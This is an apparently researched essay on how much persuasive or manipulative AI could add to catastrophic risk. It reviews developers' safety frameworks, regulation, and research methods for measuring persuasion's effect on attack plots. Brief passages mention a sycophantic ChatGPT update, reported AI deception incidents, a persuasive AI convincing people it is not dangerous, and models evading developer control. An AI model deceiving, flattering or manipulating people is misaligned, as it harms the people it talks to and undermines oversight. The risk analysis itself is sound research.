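The same AI model can talk to millions of people at once, which no human persuader can do even with the same skill. Large organisations have achieved part of this with human labour, for example by paying people to write social media posts, although a post cannot answer a reader's objections. Barnes cites an estimate that paid workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts, or 0.5 percent of the total, to improve opinion of the government.

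Persuading people through conversation has been laborious because the persuader must work out what to say to each person. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz models this task mathematically and proves that finding a persuasive message is computationally hard in general, while accepting one that somebody else supplies is easy. AI could make finding such messages much easier.

A developer could also learn from far more conversations than any human has. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 5 million hours, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations. After each one, the developer could ask whether the person's opinion had changed. The professional canvassers who lost to AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations. But what people say just after a conversation may differ from what they do months later, and data on lasting effects would be slower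 to collect.

Scale helps much less when the request is illegal. Suppose one person in 10,000 reports an attempt to recruit them for an attack. A recruiter who approaches 100 people has a 1 percent chance of being reported. With 10,000 people the chance is 63 percent, and with a million the recruiter should expect 100 reports. Influence that gives people nothing to report doesn't carry this risk. In an election with 100 million voters and a result of 50.4 to 49.6 percent, changing slightly more than 400,000 votes would change the winner. A shift that small could therefore put someone in charge of an army, but it would hardly help a small group that needs to recruit one microbiologist.

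Scale can also weaken safeguards that rely on several people's judgement. Requiring several officials to consent protects little if one lie would convince them all, which is more likely when they take advice from the same AI model. A widely used model could spread this weakness to thousands of organisations. But a lie told in so many places would be easier to discover, since any official who checked it against an independent source could warn the rest.

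## Do AI developers and regulators treat manipulation as a severe risk?

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. They set thresholds for these capabilities and commit to precautions once a model reaches one. OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion but dropped them in April 2025. Google added one for manipulation five months later. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists manipulation among the risks companies should assess, while California's law on advanced AI does not list it separately.

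### Why OpenAI tracked persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI's reason for including persuasion was cost. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce any content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. The framework set four levels:

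| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI thought a model at the critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. The AI that beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments clearly meets the definition of medium, since it moved opinions almost three times as far as ordinary people did. It is harder to say whether it reaches high, because the framework has no method for comparing a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent".

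### The five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this list with biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but did not yet qualify for the main list, and it left persuasion out of those too. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop testing models for persuasion risks before release. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor for misuse.

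OpenAI explained that many of these problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws that help people trace where AI content came from. It added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". There are five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
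- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, though its explanation mentions the definition of severe harm. Insufficient severity would be a weak reason to exclude persuasion, because the criterion requires only a plausible scenario, and the Rwandan radio station RTLM may have caused about 50,000 deaths with a weak signal and no AI. It is also easy to find a pathway. For example, the XZ Utils attacker won one maintainer's trust and came close to getting a backdoor into many servers.

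The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a better reason for leaving it out, since researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could recruit someone for a mass killing. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI's decision partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Biological tests have a similar weakness, but they can at least measure a step in a real attack, such as producing a virus from its genetic sequence. However, poor measurement would justify making persuasion a research category rather than leaving it out altogether, since OpenAI created those categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously.

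Whether the harm is new depends on how it is described. People swung elections and recruited killers long before AI. But in 2021, holding a persuasive conversation with each of several million voters would have taken an enormous paid staff, and the criterion counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it as cheaply. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning to include persuasion in 2023.

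Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that only the last criterion could technically exclude persuasion. Public opinion usually shifts slowly, and voters can often remove a government they regret electing. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that can be repaired later, but he objects that people influenced by a very persuasive AI system may not want to repair them. Such a system could also convince the people who talk to it that it is not dangerously persuasive.

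His objection is strong for a system at OpenAI's old critical level but weaker for today's chatbots, whose persuasive effects mostly fade within months. But today's models could still contribute to immediate harms, for example by helping an attacker trick an employee into giving up the password to a power grid's controls. The last criterion therefore excludes persuasion only if one considers just the slow change of beliefs across a population, rather than also the harm that can come from deceiving one person.

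Goldman and Kahn also quote other critics. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought OpenAI had ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Much of the harm to individual children would fall below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so it is more a reason for other safeguards than for including persuasion in this framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks from their own rules just as models came closer to posing them.

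OpenAI may revisit the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) described Astra as the first model to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 update. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of the framework.

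### Google's exploratory threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), so a model can reach the level even if rival chatbots are just as manipulative.

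Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as a risk domain, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for that domain. Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests on the methods of Akbulut and colleagues, who found that Gemini 3 Pro changed more beliefs than written cards did. These findings are compatible because a model can be more persuasive than a card without being persuasive enough to cause severe harm.

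In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google argues against expensive measures to stop people from stealing a model that reaches the threshold, because manipulation would cause harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself on a large scale. Yet it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it raised the level for all three in April 2026.

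Google's reasons apply better to propaganda than to deception aimed at one person. Journalists and rival parties can expose a campaign that reaches millions of voters, but they will probably never hear about a conversation with one software maintainer. The attacker who deceived the maintainer of axios needed only about two weeks. A better argument against costly security, which Google does not make, is that attackers could retrain a small, freely available model instead of stealing a large one.

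The framework also has a lower set of thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google introduced these in April 2026 for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. So a model that greatly helped fraudsters, for example, might not reach any manipulation threshold.

Anthropic was more cautious. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Google faced the same uncertainty a year later but set a provisional threshold, which at least obliges the company to test for manipulation, even if nobody knows whether the threshold is in the right place.

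### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing it must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Its definition covers attempts to influence either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it includes an attacker who targets one general or minister. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament had complained that an earlier draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

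California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that evade their developers' control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. These crimes include theft by false pretences, so the law covers an AI system that defrauds people on its own, but it has no general category for people who use AI to manipulate others.

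OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules. It includes harmful manipulation, presumably because of the EU code, since California's law does not require it. OpenAI treats manipulation as a systemic risk here but excludes it from the earlier framework, which, according to OpenAI (2026), "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

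The new framework does much less about manipulation than about the other three risks. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of those and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation it sets no tiers, describes its approach as exploratory, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Monitoring works well for influence campaigns, which need many accounts and messages that the company can detect. It works less well for a single deception, because a request to draft a friendly message to a colleague may look harmless. It also can't detect an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

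OpenAI's description of the risk has a narrower emphasis than the EU's. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes. None involves persuading a particular person whose help an attack needs.

### A capability that makes other harms more likely

All these frameworks divide risk into separate domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they can easily miss harms that persuasion makes more likely in other domains.

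Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.4 percent from biological attacks, 0.3 percent from cyberattacks and 0.3 percent from coups. If persuasive AI made each of these a fifth more likely, it would add 0.2 percentage points in total, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes in one year. Suppose also that influence campaigns have a 0.05 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe directly. A company that counted only the direct harms of manipulation would find the 0.05 points and miss four fifths of the total effect. Its biology and cybersecurity teams would miss their parts too if they tested only technical help. A biology team that did test the effect of persuasion would find just 0.08 points, which might seem too small to act on.

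OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker might have to deceive a supplier at the acquisition stage, but no stage covers recruiting a specialist, which Aum Shinrikyo apparently failed to do.

OpenAI recognises that an attack may depend on influencing people. In 2023 it placed tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In 2025 it moved social engineering to a research category called long-range autonomy, which covers models that could carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction. That category would not cover a person using a model to deceive a software maintainer, although OpenAI's cybersecurity tests might cover part of what the model did.

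OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a research category partly because an attacker would face physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, which limit how much a chatbot's advice could help. But people guard fissile material, and the known thefts involved insiders, so a persuasive model might help an attacker past a barrier that OpenAI describes as physical. The attacker would still have to build the bomb, so OpenAI's conclusion may be right even though this part of its reasoning is incomplete.

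Google describes AI that speeds up AI research as a "cross-cutting risk factor" because such AI could lead to severe harm in several ways, and recommends stronger security for it than for models that help with weapons. Google could describe manipulation the same way but classes it as a form of misuse. Even if Google changed this, manipulation might not need equally strong security, because faster AI research could improve every other capability, whereas better persuasion helps only with the steps of a plot that depend on people.

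Assessing risks in separate domains also has practical advantages. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories would probably interact, but kept them apart so that specialists could design tests for their own fields and a rise in any one risk would trigger precautions. A company could keep those advantages by testing persuasion separately and passing the results to the teams that assess weapons and cyberattacks. Those teams would then need an estimate of how often plots fail because the plotters cannot get people to help, which neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework includes.

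## What evidence could settle how much manipulation adds?

The ideal evidence would come from comparing the same plotters with and without an AI system that manipulates people for them, but nobody can run that comparison on real catastrophes. Researchers can study parts of it, such as why past plots stopped or how effectively AI can get people to act. The record of failed plots is the most obvious source, but it is probably biased against finding that plotters lacked helpers.

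### Coding failed and abandoned plots

Researchers could record the step at which each known plot stopped, then count how many failed for lack of materials or skill and how many for lack of helpers. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, already has much of the data this would require. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a START database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which violent groups or individuals pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They carried out or attempted an attack in 284 of these events and did not get that far in the other 309.

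These data seem to show that skill was scarce. Markus Binder reports that the plotters generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. He could confirm that plotters abandoned 32 of the plots and in 12 of those cases then planned a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, for example, an Islamic State cell dropped a plan for a chemical attack, failed to get a hidden bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan before the authorities stopped it. Plotters who switch to bombs are evidently willing to kill, but they may still lack a chemist willing to help.

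However, the records are too incomplete for a reliable count. START used only public sources and interviewed nobody, and it has no education data for 393 of the 541 people in its companion database of individual plotters. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, a study of how authorities stopped such plots, found that many successes came from searches and surveillance, but the reasons for others are unknown.

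Police decisions also affect where a plot appears to stop. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots and separates those that failed because the plotters made mistakes or had second thoughts from those that other people foiled. Others wholly or partly foiled 82 percent, mostly through surveillance and informants. Of the 114 plots with enough information, 61 came to light when the plotters first communicated their intent. In 12 of those 61, the plotters still reached the final step, usually because undercover officers had given them fake weapons.

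A coder could reasonably attribute the failure of one of those 12 plots to materials, secrecy or cooperation, because the plotter had no weapon, confided in the wrong person, and had no trustworthy accomplice who could have supplied a real weapon. It would be better to record the state of every input than to choose one as the cause, because several shortages may each have been enough to stop the plot, as Bleek thinks happened at Aum Shinrikyo.

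### Plots that leave no record

A person who wants to carry out an attack but never finds a partner usually leaves no record for researchers to find. Suppose 1,000 people each want to start a plot that needs at least two members. Of these, 900 never find a second member, and the other 100 either attack or fail for some other reason. If researchers eventually learn of 2 percent of the 900 and 80 percent of the 100, their dataset contains 98 plots, 18 of which failed for lack of a second member. They would conclude that failure to recruit stopped 18 percent of plots, when the true figure is 90 percent.

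Some technical failures also go unrecorded, such as when someone tries to grow a microbe in a garage and gives up. But the undercount is probably worse for failed recruitment, because a plot that doesn't attract more people is harder to notice.

Research on rebel groups gives an idea of how large such gaps can be. In *How Insurgency Begins*, Lewis counted every rebel group formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that failed early. She found 16, and 12 of them could not hold a base in the country for more than a month or two. Only seven of the 16 appear in a widely used database that requires at least 25 battle deaths in a year. She also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa, 32 percent of which appear in the same database, according to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

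After studying the missing groups, Lewis argues that new rebels depend above all on villagers not telling the government who and where they are. Even the Lord's Resistance Army began by trying to win villagers over with songs and friendliness. New groups rarely use threats because they are too weak to find and punish informers. So villagers' silence can be the binding constraint early on. This is weaker evidence that persuasive skill matters, because in Lewis's account survival depended largely on the family networks through which villagers heard rumours about the rebels. Even her list leaves out would-be rebels who never formed a group.

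The choice of what to count also affects terrorism research. *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025) used data on jihadism in Europe to show that studies of what predicts terrorism can reach different results depending on whether they count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. The dataset described in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (Nesser, 2024) therefore includes plots that the authorities foiled.

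Including more plots brings in rumours, though. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* describes a dataset that excludes any plot if the information on perpetrator, target and preparation is too vague on all three counts. The rule is sensible, but it probably also removes many plots that ended before anyone had chosen a target.

Researchers also cannot assume that successful plots faced the same obstacles as failed ones. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) compared jihadi killings in the United States with unsuccessful plots and found important differences in both the plotters and their intended crimes. Researchers could fill some of the gaps by asking convicted plotters whom they considered approaching, who refused, and what they did next.

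### Process tracing

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case against detailed evidence from that case. One explanation might be that a group's biological plot failed because no competent microbiologist would join. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) and BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describe four kinds of test, which differ in how much a result can prove.

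- A straw-in-the-wind test gives a hint. The group's leader complained about the quality of the staff.
- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain a candidate. If the group already had a competent microbiologist, the hypothesis is wrong.
- Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does little damage. Investigators find a letter in which a microbiologist refuses to join, and a note from the leader cancelling the project for that reason.
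- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. The project stops when the microbiologist refuses and succeeds when a second one agrees, with nothing else changed.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent belief in the hypothesis. If it is true, there is a 20 percent chance that the letter and note would turn up, and if it is false, a 1 percent chance. Finding them raises the analyst's belief to 83 percent:

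(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Failing to find them lowers it only to 17 percent, so having no record of refusals in most plots is weak evidence that nobody refused.

For Aum Shinrikyo, the most useful evidence would be testimony about specialists the cult tried and failed to recruit. Much of that testimony can no longer be collected, because Japan executed 13 members in 2018, including Asahara and the chief biologist. BetterEvaluation notes that doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rare even in ordinary evaluations, and secret groups have good reason to destroy it.

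### Necessary-condition analysis

*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2015) sets out a method for finding conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for an outcome. The method tests whether the outcome ever occurs without the cause, while most statistical methods test whether the cause raises the outcome on average. ERIM's *Chapter 2 Theory* describes a looser version, which tests whether the outcome is typically absent without the cause.

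A researcher could plot past attacks with the number of willing participants on the horizontal axis and the number of deaths on the vertical axis. If large attacks need many participants, the upper-left corner will be empty. The researcher would then draw a ceiling line along the edge of the empty region and measure how much of the graph that region covers. The researcher could also use the line to make a "bottleneck table" of the fewest participants that each level of harm has required.

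So far, no one acting without accomplices has killed thousands of people in an attack. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, who apparently acted alone, killed five people, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 took 19 hijackers. Markus Binder counts 12 individuals who killed five or more people each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 203 between them. If one person acting alone killed thousands with a pathogen, that would show that a catastrophe does not always need accomplices.

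An empty corner is weaker evidence when catastrophes are rare. If half of all plots had few participants and the number made no difference to the outcome, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three catastrophes all fell in the other half. According to *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, the method also suits quantities with natural units, such as the number of participants, better than hidden traits that researchers infer from tests, such as loyalty.

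Even if a study found no case of mass harm carried out without willing helpers, it would show only that cooperation was necessary, not that it was scarce. Aum Shinrikyo would fit that finding even though it had plenty of willing members.

### Natural experiments

Yanagizawa-Drott's study of Rwanda compared villages that could hear RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal. A similar study of AI would need access to a persuasive model to vary for reasons equally unrelated to people's views, such as an outage or a launch that reaches some regions before others. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. The update suddenly changed what a very large number of people heard, but it reached most users at about the same time, so it left no obvious comparison group.

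If plotters lack willing people, exposure to persuasive AI should increase the number of people who join plots, including people with rare skills or access. If they lack skill, any extra recruits should make little difference to how many technically difficult attacks succeed. But the same chatbot can supply both persuasion and technical advice, so researchers would have to look for places or periods in which only one changed, for instance because a developer had tightened its rules on biology alone.

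Several things would have to hold before anyone could apply the Rwandan estimate to AI:

- Private conversations would have to work as well as public broadcasts, which listeners know their neighbours can hear too.
- People would have to attach as much authority to the AI system as they did to RTLM.
- The act would have to be similar, but a terrorist recruiter asks for a crime that the authorities would punish.

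A chatbot can also answer a listener's doubts, which a radio station cannot, so the Rwandan figure could be too low as well as too high. The figure is most relevant to the case of a government that uses AI to prepare its citizens for mass violence. It is almost no help in estimating a small group's chances of recruiting a microbiologist.

### Randomised trials with behaviour as the outcome

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the closest existing trials to what is needed. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI model talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a website. Compared with a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral subject, the share who signed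 was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

These trials suggest that studies of opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. The first compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found a correlation of 0.05 between how much they changed opinions and how many signatures they produced. The second compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be about 0.5. The two outcomes also seem to have different causes. Participants who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but were not more likely to sign.

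The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition and the behaviour of people who did. Violent groups may likewise have more to gain from getting sympathisers to act than from converting opponents. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss any effect on sympathisers' behaviour.

Signing a petition takes very little effort, however. The first experiment also asked participants to click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

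#### How many people a trial would need

Suppose one person in 100,000 would help with an attack if asked, and AI doubles that to two in 100,000. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares who act without and with AI. The number of people that each group needs is approximately

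n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. For these shares, n is about 2.35 million.

| Share who act without AI | Share who act with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |

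The two groups together would have 4.7 million people, about 60 times as many as the largest persuasion experiments so far. The trial would cost about $11 million at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid through a survey company, if anyone could recruit that many people at that price. The ethical obstacle is much larger than the cost. About 24 people in the control group and 47 in the AI group would agree to help, so a successful trial would have made willing accomplices of about 23 people who would otherwise have refused.

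Choosing participants who are closer to violence would make the study smaller but require extensive screening. Suppose a questionnaire could pick out the 1 percent of the population that contains everyone who might agree. Within that 1 percent, one in 1,000 would act, so each group would need only 23,500 people. But to find the 47,000 people for both groups, the researchers would have to screen 4.7 million.

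The same arithmetic limits natural experiments. START counted 121 jihadist plots in the United States, or about five a year. If half the country had access to a persuasive AI system that doubled the rate of plots, it would take about ten years to detect the difference reliably.

#### Ethical limits and substitutes for the real outcome

Researchers therefore measure a harmless outcome as a proxy for the one they care about. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could not justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they invented charities, investment funds and supplements, and told participants the truth afterwards. They reason that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. That makes a small donation a sensible proxy for mass manipulation, but a poor one for recruiting a laboratory technician, which requires a very large change in one person.

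Some participants may also act as they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can hardly explain effects on opinion that last for months. That argument does not apply to the effect they found on donations, which had disappeared when they tested again.

Researchers could develop better proxies by measuring how AI's effect changes as requests become more demanding, from signing a petition to giving up a weekend or registering as a stem-cell donor. If the effect shrank steadily towards zero, persuasion would probably add little to plots that require great sacrifice. If the effect stayed strong, there would be more reason for concern, although none of these acts is wrong, and a moral objection may be harder to overcome than reluctance to make a sacrifice.

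Companies that already test their staff with fake phishing emails could test AI-written deception in the same way. They could measure how often staff fall for the deception and how often they report it. If 2 percent of staff fell for a human attacker's attempt and 4 percent for an AI system's, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The results would be good evidence about password theft but weak evidence about recruiting knowing accomplices, because staff who fall for a trick have not agreed to help with a crime.

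### Exercises that vary skill and persuasion separately

None of these trials shows how persuasion combines with technical skill. An exercise could test this with a harmless task structured like a plot, such as building an unfamiliar electronic device. Storekeepers would hold the parts and lose money if they released them without permission, one step would need a specialist who was free to refuse, and anyone a team approached could report it and end its attempt. Each team would get an AI system that gives technical help, one that helps them win people over, both, or neither.

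Suppose 10 percent of teams succeed without help, 40 percent with technical help and 20 percent with persuasive help. If the steps multiply, as in the chain model, 80 percent should succeed with both. Persuasive help would then add 10 percentage points for teams without technical help and 40 points for teams with it. If the bottleneck model were right and skill were the scarcest input, persuasive help would add nothing until a team also had technical help.

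The effect of persuasion would also be much easier to detect among skilled teams. By the same formula, detecting a rise in success rate from 40 to 80 percent takes about 20 teams in each group, compared with nearly 200 for a rise from 10 to 20 percent. An exercise that gave persuasive help only to novices could easily miss a large effect among experts.

The main weakness is that the organisers decide how hard the storekeepers are to persuade. Most teams may persuade storekeepers who stand to lose £1, but few will persuade those who stand to lose £1,000. The organisers could run the exercise at several stakes and report how the results change. Even then, everyone would know it was a game. The exercise could show how skill and persuasion combine, but not which of them real attackers lack.

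A simpler version would extend the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants had to work alone. A new trial, on an equally harmless task, could compare novices working with a willing expert to novices who had only an AI model. If the expert helped far more, attackers would still benefit from persuading an expert to help them. If the model helped just as much, attackers would need the expert less, and persuasion would matter less.

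### Expert estimates and sensitivity analysis

Experts could estimate the chance of success at each step of a pathway, with and without AI persuasion. They could then use sensitivity analysis, changing one estimate at a time to see which ones the answer depends on.

In the invented pathway used earlier, the chances were 0.1 for materials, 0.05 for skill, 0.3 for people, 0.4 for secrecy and 0.5 for delivery. Suppose AI persuasion raises the chance for people from 0.3 to 0.45. Successes per 10,000 attempts then rise from 3 to 4.5, an increase of 50 percent. The table shows what happens if experts disagree about one estimate and accept the rest.

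| Estimate that varies | Range | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | 50% |
| Materials | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.75 to 3 | 50% |
| Skill | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 7.5 | 50% |
| Secrecy | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.75 to 2.25 | 50% |
| People, with AI | 0.31 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 3 | 3% to 100% |
| People, without AI | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 13% to 800% |

Estimates of attackers' skill affect how many extra catastrophes we should expect persuasion to cause, but not the proportion by which it raises the risk. That proportion depends only on the chance of recruiting the necessary people with and without AI. The rate at which human recruiters already succeed has the largest effect on the proportion, but it is the least studied number in the table.

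Changing one estimate at a time assumes that the steps are independent. If a persuasive AI system also made people less likely to report a plot, the chances of recruiting people and of keeping the plot secret would both rise, and the table would understate the system's effect. Experts should estimate such links directly.

Dividing a pathway into many steps can also distort the estimate of its overall chance of success. Suppose a plot has 20 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, but a cautious expert gives each 90 percent. The true chance that the plot succeeds is 82 percent, but the expert's estimates multiply to only 12 percent. Asking experts for the overall chance as well as the chance of each step would expose such errors.

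Expert surveys mostly show where experts disagree. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed selected researchers for FAR.AI and found that the researchers disagreed about which scenarios are riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is. Averaging such answers would hide the disagreement. If one expert puts the chance of getting the necessary people at 0.3 and another at 0.003, the average of about 0.15 matches neither view.

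### Incident monitoring

Real incidents avoid the artificiality of experiments, but nobody collects them well enough yet. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. According to *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, understanding of cause and effect in reported harms such as suicide and fraud is "still quite immature". Common Dreams reports on researchers who gathered hundreds of mostly low-stakes incidents of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and who want governments to monitor such behaviour as they monitor disease outbreaks.

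For each incident, investigators would need to record how many people the attacker approached, how many refused and how many reported the approach, because a list of successful manipulations would be weak evidence of what AI added. They would also need to know whether the attacker had already tried money, threats or a human recruiter. A case in which someone refused a bribe and later fell for an AI-assisted deception would be much better evidence than one in which the person might have taken a bribe.

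Investigators could estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing independent lists. Suppose the police know of 40 cases and AI developers know of 50, with ten on both lists. The developers know of a quarter of the police's cases, so if they also know of a quarter of all cases, the total is about 200. This method misses cases that neither group could find, such as an attacker who ran a downloaded model at home and persuaded someone who never told anyone. The number of reports can also rise just because people have learned to look for AI.

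Monitoring is also slow. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Because catastrophes are too rare to wait for, monitoring would have to focus on smaller crimes and failed attempts.

### Observations that would favour one view

The table lists results that would be more likely if one view were right than if the other were.

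| Source of evidence | Plotters mainly lack materials and skill | Plotters mainly lack willing people, and persuasion supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed histories of failed plots | Groups had the experts they wanted and still failed | Groups stopped when particular people refused and resumed when someone agreed |
| Interviews with people who gave up on an attack | Most had partners but could not make the weapon | Most never found a partner they trusted |
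| Changes in access to persuasive AI | More people join plots, but difficult attacks succeed no more often | People with rare skills or access join, and difficult attacks succeed more often |
| Trials with increasingly costly requests | AI's effect shrinks towards zero as the cost rises | AI's effect holds up, especially among people who already sympathise |
| Deception tests on consenting organisations | Staff yield to AI no more often than to human attackers, or report it more | Staff yield more often and report less |
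| Team exercises | Persuasive help adds little even to skilled teams | Persuasive help adds a great deal once teams have the skill |
| Laboratory trials with human experts | An AI model helps novices as much as a willing expert does | A willing expert helps far more than an AI model does |
| Records of real incidents | AI mostly wins over people who would have helped for money | AI wins over people who had refused money and human recruiters |
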